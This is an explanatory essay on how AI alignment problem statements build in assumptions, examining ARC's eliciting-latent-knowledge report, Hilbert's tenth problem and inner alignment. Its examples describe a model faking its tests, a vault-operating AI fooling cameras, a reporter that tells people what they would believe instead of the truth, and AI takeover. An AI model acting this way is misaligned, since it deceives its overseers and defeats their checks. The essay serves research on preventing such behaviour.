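# How alignment problem statements build in assumptions about their solutions

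## What an alignment problem statement contains

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what the people who build and use them intend. A problem statement in this field describes the harm to prevent, the setting, the methods allowed, and the rule for judging proposals. Because the field is young and has few standard problems, its researchers put much effort into stating problems, and a well-known statement can guide other people's work for years. A built-in assumption is anything the statement relies on, openly or not, that the harm itself does not require. Many built-in assumptions only save time, but some determine in advance which kind of solution can succeed.

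### Training, and how it goes wrong

Most of the systems that alignment researchers study are trained models. Each is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. During training, a computer sets the parameters by optimizing a quantity that the developers choose, called the base objective.

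Often the base objective is a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. In its first stage of training, a language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The loss is high if the model gave the true next word a low probability. Training computes how a tiny change to each parameter would affect the loss, then shifts all the parameters in the direction that lowers it. One step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L(θ) is the loss, ∇L(θ) is how steeply the loss rises with each parameter, and η is a small step size. Training repeats this step a huge number of times. In reinforcement learning, the base objective is a reward, a score for what the model does, such as whether a program it wrote passes its tests, and training raises the score.

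All this determines how well the model scores on the training cases, but not why it scores well. A model that writes working programs and a model that recognises the tests and fakes the expected outputs can earn the same reward, and developers who look only at the scores cannot tell them apart. The developers may have chosen a score that measures the wrong thing. Even if the score measures the right thing, the model may learn a different rule that matches it on the training cases but not elsewhere. And once a model does work that people cannot check, their ratings become a much less useful guide. The well-known problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) starts from this last difficulty. It is the problem of getting a trained model to report what it knows, including what its human evaluators cannot see.

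### Four parts, and a working test

In an invented problem statement about the program-writing model, the problem is that models that write software sometimes fake their tests, and companies then run broken code. The statement assumes that the model learns by reinforcement from test results and that nobody has time to read its programs. The goal is to find a change to the training procedure after which the model never fakes a test.

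The harm is that companies run broken code. The setting is how the model learns and the shortage of readers. The allowed methods are changes to the training procedure. The word "never" sets the success test, which is the rule for deciding whether a proposal has solved the problem.

Any of these parts can contain an assumption. The description of the harm attributes it to faked tests, although programs written honestly by an incompetent model also break. The setting treats the shortage of readers as fixed, although a company could hire some. The list of methods leaves out everything except training, such as a separate team that writes secret tests or a rule that no program goes live without review. The success test rules out a method that reduces faking from one program in ten to one in a million, even if the company would then lose more money to power cuts than to faking.

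Few real texts label these parts clearly. The reader often has to infer the success test from the proposals the author rejects, and the harm from an opening story.

The comparisons in the following chapters use one working test, which is whether a method that would prevent the harm would also count as a solution under the statement's success test. If it would not, or if the rules bar the method from being entered, the statement favours a solution. The team with the secret tests would keep broken code out of use but could not enter the invented contest, so the invented statement favours solutions by training.

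This test is a working rule devised for this purpose, not one taken from the literature on research problems, and it has weaknesses. It takes the description of the harm as given, so one has to ask separately whether that description is too narrow. It also requires judging whether a method would prevent the harm. People will disagree about that when the harm comes from AI systems that nobody has built yet, and they will then disagree about what the statement favours.

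The test also does not distinguish a restriction that the author states from one that nobody noticed. Cryptography shows why the difference matters. Cryptographers prove most of their guarantees against an attacker whose computing time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the secret key. They write this limit into the theorem, so anyone who fears a stronger attacker can see that the proof does not cover that case. The same proofs also assumed that the attacker sees only the messages, but few people wrote that down. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that the time a device takes to compute can reveal its secret key, and a few years later he and two colleagues did the same with its power consumption. Neither attack contradicted the theorems, which did not cover an attacker who could take such measurements.

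Strictly speaking, an assumption is smuggled into a problem statement only if it is unwritten. A declared restriction may be unwise and may heavily favour one solution, but readers can dispute it or work on something else. A declared restriction can still become hidden later. If an author states it on the third page and summaries leave it out, people who read only the summaries will take it for part of the problem.

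Some assumptions come from the reader. *Perception of Problem Constraints*, an article on problem solving in management, traces them to the solver's earlier experience. Habitual methods and the tendency to see a thing only in its usual function affect which constraints a person perceives in the next problem, and this can help or hinder the solver. A machine learning researcher may well read "stop the model from faking tests" as a request for a new training method, though the wording also allows a team of reviewers.

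### Hilbert's tenth problem

Mathematics has an example of a problem statement with a built-in assumption that turned out to be false. The published version of David Hilbert's 1900 Paris lecture lists 23 open problems. The tenth concerns Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients for which only whole-number solutions count. For instance, x² + y² = z² has solutions such as 3, 4 and 5, while 2x − 4y = 1 has none, because its left side is always even. Hilbert asked for a process that would determine, in a finite number of operations, whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution. His request assumed that such a process exists.

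Hilbert's process would have to be able to return "no" when an equation has no solution, which a search cannot do. A computer can try every combination of whole numbers in turn and stop if it finds a solution, but if none exists it will run forever. While it is running, an onlooker cannot tell whether a solution exists. Nobody knew a solution of x³ + y³ + z³ = 33 until 2019, when Andrew Booker found one whose numbers have sixteen digits.

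His wording presupposed that such a process exists. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that it does not, building on two decades of work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. Between them they showed that for every set S of natural numbers that a computer program can list, there is a polynomial P with whole-number coefficients such that

n belongs to S exactly when P(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has a solution in whole numbers x₁, …, xₖ.

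We can number all computer programs and call the set of those that eventually halt S. A program can list S by running all programs side by side and writing down the number of each one that stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts. If Hilbert's process existed, we could apply it to the equation for program n to find out whether that program halts. Turing's proof rules this out, so there is no such process.

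An impossibility proof would not count as a solution to Hilbert's tenth problem as stated, because Hilbert asked for a process, and a proof that none exists is not a process. It would count under the wider test he gave in the same lecture, where he said that a problem sometimes proves insoluble in the sense intended and that a rigorous proof of this also settles it.

The problem still favoured a positive answer in a less visible way, though nothing suggests that Hilbert meant it to. In 1900 nobody had an exact definition of a "process". Mathematicians would have recognised a working process without one, but they could not begin to prove that none existed, because such a proof has to cover every possible process. Alonzo Church and Turing supplied definitions only in 1936.

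The problem was still fruitful. The theorem that links listable sets with polynomials has unexpected consequences. For example, there is a polynomial whose positive values are exactly the prime numbers, and in 1976 James Jones and three colleagues wrote one out in 26 variables. The false presupposition did no lasting damage because the request was precise enough for people to discover that nothing could meet it, and because that discovery counted as an answer. Anyone who cites Hilbert's precedent to defend an alignment problem statement should be able to show that the statement has both features.

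### Problems as constraints

If even Hilbert's sentence presupposed something about its answer, perhaps every problem does. The philosopher of science Thomas Nickles developed a view of this kind in *Scientific Problems and Constraints* (1978), which asked how far a scientific problem can be identified with the constraints on its satisfactory solution. His example was black-body radiation between 1859 and 1900. A black body absorbs all the light that falls on it, and when hot it glows with a spectrum that depends only on its temperature. Physicists wanted the formula for that spectrum.

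In the history of the formula, physicists made progress because each constraint ruled out candidates. At first, almost any function of the frequency ν and the temperature T was a candidate. In 1893 Wilhelm Wien showed that the energy density must have the form ν³F(ν/T), which left only a function F of a single variable to find. In 1900 measurements by Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum showed that at low frequencies the energy grows in proportion to the temperature, which ruled out the formula that Wien had proposed. Max Planck's formula, with F(x) = a/(eᵇˣ − 1) for constants a and b, met both conditions. But the physicists had also taken for granted the classical assumption that an oscillator's energy can have any value, and the quantum theory that later explained Planck's formula dropped it.

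In a 1981 paper, Nickles defined a problem as all the constraints on the solution plus the demand that somebody find an object that satisfies them. Two problems differ exactly to the extent that their constraints differ. The constraints need not all be written down, or even known, when work begins. Researchers discover some along the way, and others shape the search without anyone having stated them. Many come from the state of the discipline at the time. The definition also answers a puzzle from Plato's *Meno* about how anyone can look for a thing without already knowing what it is. The searcher lacks the solution but has the conditions it must meet, and can recognise it by those.

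On Nickles's account, an alignment problem statement has to constrain its solutions. A statement with no constraints, such as "make AI go well", gives no way to tell a solution from anything else, so it is not yet a problem that a person could work on. Because every problem statement restricts its solutions, the restriction does not by itself show that a statement is biased.

I think this succeeds as a general reply to the charge, but it shows only that a statement needs some constraints, not that any particular constraint is justified.

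The invented example requires that the programs work and that only training may change. Only the first requirement comes from the harm, and the working test is aimed at constraints like the second.

The classical accounts of problems may not fit alignment, which is largely an applied field. Elliott (2019), in *Research Problems*, observes that these accounts concentrate on intellectual problems, often defined in relation to theories, and that no existing account covers both these and the problems that scientists call practical or applied. An applied problem can disappear without anyone meeting its stated constraints, as when a company stops running code that no one has reviewed, whereas no change of policy could have removed the black-body question. Nickles's definition can stretch to such cases because it ties every problem to a goal that somebody pursues, but applying it requires separating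 the goal from the constraints, which is not always easy in alignment texts.

A more radical answer is to do without the problem statement. *Identifying Viable “Need–Solution Pairs”* describes people who come upon a solution, immediately see a need it would serve, and state the problem afterwards or never. The article argues that, under some conditions, this saves the effort of formulating a problem and avoids the limits that any formulation places on the possible solutions. For example, a company that introduced code review for legal reasons might discover that the reviews had also stopped faked tests from mattering. A whole research field probably could not rely on such discoveries, though, because people who want strangers to share the work have to write something down.

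### Wicked problems

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning respectively at Berkeley, took a gloomier view based on social policy. They distinguished "tame" problems, such as a chess puzzle or an equation, from "wicked" ones, such as street crime. One person can state a tame problem in full, another can solve it, and both will agree on when it is solved. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation and no rule for when to stop working on it, and its solutions can be judged better or worse but not true or false.

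Rittel and Webber deny that a wicked problem has a definitive formulation because a planner has to know which information matters in order to describe it, and that depends on the solution the planner has in view. Someone who blames street crime on a lack of police will collect figures on patrols, while someone who blames it on a lack of opportunity will collect figures on jobs. Each explanation already points to a remedy. The two can't settle their disagreement by looking at results either, because, as Rittel and Webber argue, a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good to measure the results against.

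On Nickles's account, a critic has the manageable task of listing the constraints and challenging those that the goal does not need. If Rittel and Webber are right, the critic can never finish the list, because each new idea for a solution brings new considerations. On either account, the critic cannot replace the biased statement with a neutral one.

Alignment has both tame and wicked problems. The invented statement about faked tests is nearly tame, because researchers can count faked tests. "Make AI systems serve everyone's interests" is wicked by almost any of Rittel and Webber's criteria. Much of the work of stating alignment problems is separating a tame part from a wicked problem, and Rittel and Webber warned planners against taming a wicked problem too early. Their warning applies less strongly to researchers, who can work on a fragment and say that it is one, but it applies fully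 to anyone who then presents the solved fragment as a solution to the whole problem.

### Filling in "AIs" and "well-behaved"

One framing from within the field starts from the sentence "Make AIs well-behaved" and deliberately leaves both terms vague. "AIs" stands for whatever systems people end up building, and "well-behaved" for whatever people actually want of them. Nobody can solve the problem as stated, so researchers have to define the two terms, and different definitions yield different problems.

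Let "AIs" mean deep learning models that answer questions, and let "well-behaved" mean that they answer as an idealised arrangement called HCH would. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of assistants, each of whom is a copy of that person with assistants of the same kind, and so on. The problem of making AIs well-behaved in this sense has a candidate solution called iterated distillation and amplification, in which developers train a model to imitate a person who can consult the current model, then let the person consult the improved model, and repeat the process.

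If "AIs" means systems trained by deep reinforcement learning, and "well-behaved" means that their goals agree with observed human behaviour, then an impossibility result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann applies. Behaviour depends on both what people want and how well they pursue it, and observation alone cannot separate the two. The same actions fit a person who wants something and pursues it rationally, and a person who wants the opposite and gets every decision wrong. Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the right one, so some assumption about how people err has to come from a source other than the observed behaviour.

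"AIs" could also mean embedded agents, which are part of the world they reason about, and "well-behaved" could mean that they handle logical uncertainty sensibly. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that follow from what an agent knows but that it has not had time to work out. Logical inductors address this problem. They are procedures that assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements so that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited amounts against them while risking only a limited loss.

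Progress on one of these problems may be no help with another. For example, a logical inductor would not qualify as an entry in the question-answering version, and the impossibility result does not apply to proposals that don't infer people's wishes from their behaviour. Under this framing, researchers can look for solutions before settling both terms, but they should state which partial answers they have assumed, because every proposed solution assumes some.

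The two terms also depend on each other. Inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained model to pursue the objective it was trained on, makes sense only if "AIs" means models that come out of a training process. It is not a problem for a researcher who expects people to program advanced AI by hand.

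## What the eliciting latent knowledge problem assumes

Like inner alignment, the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) makes sense only if "AIs" means models produced by training, but its statement assumes much more than that. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the problem in December 2021 in the report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The report explains the problem through an imaginary building, demonstrates a way of researching it, and then rejects one proposed solution after another. It states most of its assumptions and gives reasons for them, so a reader can check each one against the harm.

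### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond from thieves. It has many sensors and actuators (parts that a computer can move), and the right combination of them can stop even a sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the building, so an AI operates it.

The AI's core is a trained model called the predictor, which takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People rate predicted videos by how good the outcome looks, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video should get the highest rating.

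People can understand a simple plan, such as closing a door when a stranger approaches, but they can judge a long, complicated plan only by its predicted video. A plan that stops the thief and a plan that lets the thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake both end with a video of a diamond on its pedestal, so both get high ratings. A plan that tampers with the camera can be rated just as highly. The search doesn't favour plans that protect the diamond, so if fooling the camera is easier than stopping the thief, the AI may well fool the camera.

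But the predictor must have taken the tampering into account to forecast what the camera would show afterwards. Information that the model uses but does not display is called latent knowledge. To extract it, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* adds a second part to the model, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. The owner can then ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and reject any plan for which the answer is no, without understanding how the theft would work.

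### Two reporters with the same score

The reporter has to be trained on cases with known answers. An obvious strategy is to let a weak AI run the vault for a while. The weak AI tampers only in clumsy ways, so people who watch the video can tell what happened and supply correct answers. The reporter is then trained to give the same answers, in the hope that it will also answer truthfully about plans that people cannot follow.

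At least two reporters would pass this training. The direct translator translates the predictor's latent knowledge into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the same video and actions, and answers with that.

Let z stand for the predictor's internal state and v for everything a person gets to see, which is the actions and the video. The direct translator's answer is T(z), and the human simulator's answer is H(v). The loss grows with every training case in which the reporter's answer differs from the label. The labels come from people who saw v, so each label is also H(v), and the human simulator has zero loss. The direct translator also has zero loss if people were right in every training case, because then T(z) = H(v) throughout. In that case, the data don't favor the direct translator, which is the honest reporter, over the human simulator.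 The two differ only once the vault's real, stronger AI finds a theft that leaves no visible trace. The direct translator then says the diamond is gone, and the human simulator says it is still there.

If people mislabel even one training case, the human simulator does better in training than a reporter that answers correctly, because it copies the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside, since the problem is already hard without them.

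To make the two reporters concrete, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables whose arrows show how they depend on one another. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "out of the country". The direct translator looks through the points until it finds the diamond, then sets the human's variable to match. The human simulator ignores the points and reasons from the predicted video as a person would.

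### The builder–breaker game

ARC does its research as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who looks for a case in which that training would go wrong. One person can play both parts. A round has five steps, and the strategy of training on easy cases goes through them like this:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy, here to train the reporter on questions that people can answer confidently.
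2. The breaker describes a test case in which the strategy might fail. Here, the predictor and the human reason with different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that case, the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead, the human simulator.
5. The builder can try to show that the breaker's scenario is implausible, by asking for details until a contradiction appears or by arguing that training would find the good reporter after all.

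If the builder succeeds at the fifth step, the breaker has to find another test case. Otherwise the builder has to find another strategy. Here the breaker wins, because the builder has no argument that training would pick the direct translator.

Builders do sometimes find a contradiction. Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, an earlier essay on the same approach, describes a scenario in which an AI predicts events by simulating physics at a very low level. The scenario turned out to be impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He then rebuilt the scenario with a coarser simulation, and the difficulty came back.

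In the next round of ARC's report, the builder changes who supplies the labels. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, while an observer checks three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer who checks all hundred. This reporter scores perfectly in training but still misses an attack that depends on physics no human knows.

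So the builder gives the people AI assistants, which explain the unknown physics to them. Christiano and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, although nobody knows how to guarantee it. The breaker replies that training finds patterns that predict well, whether or not anyone can understand them, and that an assistant able to explain all of them might need far more computation to train than the predictor did. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* compares a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does, which would plausibly take much more computation to train. The breaker wins this round only because the problem statement limits how much computation a solution may use.

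### Which assumptions the harm requires

Applying the working test means checking whether a method that would prevent the harm would also count as a solution, which requires a description of the harm. The ELK report gives two. In the story, the owner of a vault believes the diamond is safe when it is gone. In the argument for why the problem matters, people depend on AI systems that know critical facts and do not report them, and eventually a powerful AI takes control from humanity. An owner can avoid losing the diamond by being careful, but being careful can't protect anyone from a takeover, because somebody else's AI might cause it.

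A careful owner might install more cameras, including cameras that watch other cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not accept it as a solution. A sufficiently capable AI might fool any number of sensors, and if the sensors did work, that would be "at best an empirical contingency". They treat a human inspector as one more sensor, since in the worst case the AI could incapacitate the inspector and write the inspection report itself. They also dislike the idea of people adding sensor after sensor to protect the diamond from their own AI.

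This restriction favours one kind of solution. Forty cameras would not count as a solution even if they kept the diamond safe and so prevented the harm. The point about contingency holds only if one accepts the worst-case standard, which needs its own defence. The dislike of an arms race is a separate and fair reason to prefer a solution to ELK over a room full of cameras, but it does not show that the cameras would fail.

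The owner could also decline to run any AI that picks incomprehensible plans by their predicted results. ARC sets this option aside because such systems might turn out to be very effective, which would give somebody a strong incentive to build one whatever everyone else decided. That argument is irrelevant to the owner of a single vault, but it matters a great deal for the takeover. It also rests on the political judgement that laws and agreements might not restrain the incentive. A treaty that did restrain it would prevent the harm, but nobody could submit it as a solution because it isn't a training strategy.

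The same worry about incentives leads ARC to take the predictor as given. An appendix to the report sets out the problem formally, starting from an "unaligned benchmark", which consists of a model architecture M, a loss function ℒ and an optimization algorithm that finds parameters with a low loss. The researcher does not choose any of these, but supplies a modified model that can also answer questions and a modified training procedure that uses a similar amount of computation. The trained model has to run in about the same time as the benchmark and achieve a similar loss when it isn't asked any questions. Above all, it must never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another.

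As written, the rule lets the new procedure retrain the whole model as long as its predictions stay about as good. In discussion, the ARC team read the rule more strictly. One reader suggested rewarding the predictor, during training, for using concepts that people can recognise, such as diamonds and robbers. The team replied that this could make the predictor less accurate, and that a developer who skipped the reward would then outcompete one who used it. They added that the idea might still work in practice if the loss of accuracy were small and developers coordinated, but that ARC was not looking for a solution of that form. By the team's own account, then, the method might prevent the harm but would fail the success test.

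The limit on computation works in the same way. A solution may use only a little more computation than the unaligned model, and ideally the extra computation should grow more slowly than the model's own. The limit allows some extra computation for the reporter. If training the reporter takes a tenth as much computation as training the predictor, doubling that amount brings it to a fifth, which the team would tolerate. A method that took ten times as much computation as the predictor would still protect every owner who used it, so preventing harm to a single owner does not require the limit. Preventing the wider harm does, assuming that many developers will choose the system that needs less computation. But removing the limit would probably not make the problem easy. Asked about a version without it, the team guessed that AI assistants would still not be enough, although the counterexamples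 became stranger and harder to state.

These restrictions are all declared, as cryptographers declare a limit on an attacker's computing time. But the stricter reading of the rule about the predictor appeared only in replies to readers, so someone working from the formal statement alone could have spent weeks on a proposal that the team would reject.

### Only clear failures count

Another restriction helps the builder. To win, the breaker has to show that the reporter gave an unambiguously wrong answer and that the model knew the right one. The question must be about something concrete that a person can easily grasp. The breaker could use a case in which a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real one, but not one in which a thief replaces the diamond's atoms one by one over many years. A question about miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease,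 would also fail, because the idea is too vague for the question to have a definite answer in most situations.

Christiano and colleagues think this narrow version of ELK may be enough for safety. If people can learn for certain whether they are alive and well, and whether the cameras show what is happening, they can put off harder questions about the future until they are wiser. But no strategy proposed so far works even in the clear cases.

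The restriction rules out no method, so it does not favour a solution. Instead, it creates the risk that a method passes the success test but leaves part of the harm in place. Suppose tiny machines in someone's brain cause them to pick the number 7 "at random". *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* would accept "randomness" as the explanation, because the human picture of the world has no better one. Protection against manipulation this subtle would have to come from somewhere else, and the report discusses it separately.

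ELK also relies on clear cases in place of an exact definition of what it means for a model to know something. It lists signs of knowledge, such as a feature of the model's computation that tracks the fact in question and lowers the loss because it does. ELK offers these signs as evidence for use in arguments. It does not expect a formal definition until somebody solves the problem, and until then it leaves people to judge whether a model knows something.

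As with Hilbert's tenth problem, showing that ELK has no solution would count as an answer. ARC would welcome a test case that defeated every strategy anyone could think of and undermined the belief that a solution exists, and in *My research methodology* Christiano calls an argument that alignment is impossible a second kind of victory. But ELK is less precise than Hilbert's problem. A proof that no training strategy works would need a definition of knowledge, much as the proof about Diophantine equations required a definition of a process. Christiano concedes that his broader problem statement is "incredibly imprecise", though he believes there is a precise problem behind it. For now, a long run of failed strategies would show only that ELK is hard, not that it is impossible.

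### One counterexample is enough

The worst-case standard rules out more proposals than any other assumption in the statement. A strategy fails as soon as the breaker describes one situation in which it could produce a bad reporter. The situation must not contradict itself or the laws of physics, but it can be as unlikely as the breaker likes. In the discussion under *My research methodology*, Christiano says he treats a story as plausible until someone proves it implausible.

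One of the proposals that fell to this standard is a penalty on complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. The direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary that says where each human concept appears in the predictor. If the dictionary is simpler, training can find it by minimizing the sum

loss on questions + λ × complexity of the reporter,

where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. Both reporters have the same loss on questions, so the simpler one wins.

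The breaker's counterexample is a very large predictor. The human simulator's complexity depends only on the human, but the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's description of the world moves further from the human one, for example from solid objects to molecules, atoms and then fields. Eventually the dictionary becomes more complex than the human simulator.

Some invented numbers show where the two standards of judgement diverge. Suppose the human simulator has a complexity of 1,000 units whatever the size of the predictor, and the direct translator's complexity is 100 units for each layer of abstraction between the AI's model and the human's. The penalty then selects the direct translator when there are fewer than 10 layers. At four layers, for example, the direct translator's complexity is only 400 units. At ten layers the two are equally complex, and at fifteen the penalty selects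 the human simulator because the direct translator's complexity has risen to 1,500 units.

Under the worst-case standard, the case with fifteen layers is enough to reject the penalty. A judge who believes there is an 80% chance of fewer than ten layers would keep it as a method that will probably work. She could also rank it above a method with a 60% chance of success and below one with a 95% chance, while all three fail under the worst-case standard. If a company could count the layers in its predictor and stopped enlarging it at eight, the penalty would protect the company completely but still fail the success test. The standard therefore favours methods that work whatever the model is like over methods that depend on a fact about the model, even one that someone could measure.

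Christiano and colleagues admit that an endless stack of physical layers is unrealistic, since the physical world has only finite complexity, but they add that existing deep learning models already look complicated enough inside to make translation difficult. They also distinguish the success test from practical advice. In an appendix on what they would do if someone suddenly handed them a powerful AI, they propose training many reporters with different penalties and distrusting any plan if even one reporter reports tampering. They think this could plausibly work in straightforward cases but would almost certainly fail for large models that run their own learning or search processes inside.

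### Why ARC keeps the worst-case standard

ARC's main worry is that a method could work on AI at about human level and break soon afterwards, before anyone had time to replace it. The invented penalty fails this way. Suppose today's predictor has six layers and each new generation adds three. The penalty works now and in the next generation, at nine layers. At twelve layers, training selects the human simulator, and nobody notices because both reporters answer every training question correctly. The judge with her 80% may be right about the present model but badly wrong about the twelve-layer model, which is the one that matters and may arrive soon if AI progress is fast.

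The other arguments are about how to do research. A researcher can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to build and test one, and can study failures that current models are too weak to show. A worst-case solution may also be easier to find than one that only works in practice, because thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is easier than describing how it behaves across messy real cases, and because a stricter requirement leaves fewer candidates to search. Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%. In *My research methodology* he also gave about even odds that theory would yield no big insights and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted both kinds of work to proceed at the same time.

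One objection to this kind of standard is that the test cases are unrealistic, since neither neural networks nor people reason purely by inference in a Bayes net. ARC answers that a method that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to succeed on complicated reasoning that includes similar simple steps. One reader who had read the report quickly took Bayes nets to be part of the game's rules, but Christiano replied that they are just a test case the breaker happened to choose. A breaker can switch to another model of human thought, and a builder can use abilities that people have and a Bayes net lacks, such as running experiments. The Bayes net is therefore not an assumption built into ELK, although the misunderstanding shows that a hurried reader can mistake a worked example for one.

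*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an essay from the same community, distinguishes several claims that people may be making when they defend worst-case assumptions. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even if they don't believe anyone is listening, mainly because a method that works under this assumption also works in milder conditions. Assuming that developers will not coordinate can serve the same purpose. A commenter on the essay adds that the worst case is often far easier to think about than a realistic one.

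The essay also distinguishes facing an opponent from drawing on a pool that contains bad options. An AI that wants to harm people will look for any gap in their defences, so closing most of the gaps achieves little. But training isn't aimed at producing a dangerous model, so if some of the models it could produce are dangerous, how common they are matters, rather than whether any exist.

Both situations occur in the SmartVault. Once the owner relies on a reporter, the AI searches for plans that get a good rating, so it will tend to find any theft that the reporter misses. The harm itself justifies worst-case reasoning here. Whether training produces the human simulator in the first place is a question of likelihood, and nothing is searching for the bad answer. ARC applies the worst-case standard to both, but only the arguments about sudden failure and efficient research can justify it for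 the choice of reporter. Those are good arguments for working this way, but weaker grounds for saying that a method with an 80% chance of producing an honest reporter has not helped.

### Ranking proposals by the risk they remove

An entrant in ARC's early 2022 contest on the problem later made this objection from experience. The entrant found the worst-case standard strange and ARC's reasons for it unconvincing, and thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much each would reduce the chance of misaligned AI. The entrant wanted to know whether the team ever thought in such terms, for example that some strategy raised the chance of getting the direct translator by two percentage points, and what the team would do if powerful AI were two years away and no one had found a worst-case solution.

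ARC cannot easily dismiss the question about timing. The standard is useful only if somebody meets it before dangerous systems arrive, and partial methods become more valuable as that date approaches. The appendix on practice shows that the team considered such an emergency, but it does not rank its proposed methods by how much risk each would remove.

Ranking is difficult too, because somebody has to supply the probabilities. The 80% in the example was invented. A real judge would have to guess how a model that does not yet exist will represent the world, and two sensible judges might say 80% and 20%. They could still agree that a case with fifteen layers defeats the penalty. The worst-case standard lets people who disagree about the future reach the same verdict, which is useful for strangers working on a shared problem. But the verdict leaves out how likely the penalty is to work, which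 is what a developer with a deadline most wants to know.

A later version of the problem could also keep the game but drop the worst-case standard. A builder could claim that a strategy has at least an 80% chance of working, and the breaker could then dispute the estimate, or the two could agree on an experiment to settle it. One critic complained that the game teaches researchers to plan around one speculative danger after another until they are considering only a small, contorted set of the possible solutions. A defender answered that builders may argue for probable conclusions as well as certain ones. If so, the complaint applies to the worst-case standard and to how people tend to play the game.

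### From ontology identification to ELK

When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and called this closely related to an older problem, ontology identification. Here, an ontology is the set of basic things an agent uses to describe the world. *Ontology identification*, a tutorial on the problem, defines it as loading a goal into an advanced agent whose representation of the world is likely to change in ways its developers did not foresee. For example, if programmers defined a goal in terms of carbon atoms, and the AI later discovered nuclear physics and stopped treating atoms as basic, it would be unclear what the goal referred to.

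The older problem also involved diamond. In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked how to specify an agent that would create as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because physics makes it fairly clear what counts as diamond. *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a website he helped start, measures success by the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. ELK keeps the diamond and the mismatch between two descriptions of the world, but changes much of the rest.

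| | Ontology identification | ELK |
|---|---|---|
| What a solver supplies | A program that pursues a goal in the outside world | A way to train a model to answer questions truthfully |
| Computing power | Unlimited | Little more than the unaligned model needs |
| Source of the mismatch | An agent whose picture of the world changes as it learns | A model that gradient descent has already produced |
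| Borderline cases | Often the focus | Set aside |

These differences change which proposals count as solutions. Suppose a program tested every possible translation between two descriptions of the world and provably found the right one, but took more steps than any real computer could. It would be a breakthrough on the older problem, but its running time would rule it out as a solution to ELK. A new loss function that made neural networks report honestly in clear cases could solve ELK, but it would not by itself specify an agent that makes diamonds. Christiano and colleagues describe their focus on gradient descent as mostly a difference of framing, though they note that it gives all their work a different character. The limit on computation is more than a difference of framing, because it disqualifies some proposals that would solve the older problem.

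A footnote near the end of "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (ELK) explains why the report does not use "narrow ontology identification", a title considered earlier. It says the name changed after conversations with other researchers, including some at MIRI, because the focus had changed enough to justify a new term, and to find one that would mean more to people who think mainly about machine learning. The older problem was also hard to state precisely, because nobody can say exactly when a trained model has a picture of the world and reasons within it. The footnote gives the opposing argument too: ELK is so broad that solving it probably means solving many other difficulties, and the narrower problem might be more productive to work on. It asks readers who find ELK important to give significant credit to the MIRI researchers who had taken up the problem long before.

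The new name was thus partly meant to attract people in machine learning, and the restrictions on cost and method came with it. ARC's report lists other versions of the difficulty, including the "pointers problem" of identifying what in the outside world corresponds to the variables in an agent's own model. ARC considers this problem essentially equivalent to ontology identification. Researchers had already stated the mismatch between two descriptions of the world without a cost limit, so the limit cannot be part of the mismatch. It comes from ARC's view of how developers will compete, and someone who expects more coordination could study the same mismatch without it.

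## What the inner alignment problem assumes

In the SmartVault, the designers wrote the search for good plans themselves, outside the trained model, which only predicts what the camera will show. The inner alignment problem starts from the possibility that training produces a model that carries out such a search itself, for a goal that nobody wrote down. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) named the problem. Earlier discussions had used the term "optimization daemons", which came from comparisons with human evolution. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to replace it because they thought it was misleading and too suggestive of a human-like mind. They introduced a new vocabulary, and much of the later argument about inner alignment is about what those words cover.

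### A search inside the model

The vocabulary rests on the definition of an optimizer. A system is an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for things, such as outputs, plans or strategies, that "score high according to some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on how it works inside, not on what it achieves. A chess program that tries out sequences of moves and keeps the one with the best evaluation is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because the comparing of alternatives was done by its designer and not by anything inside the cap.

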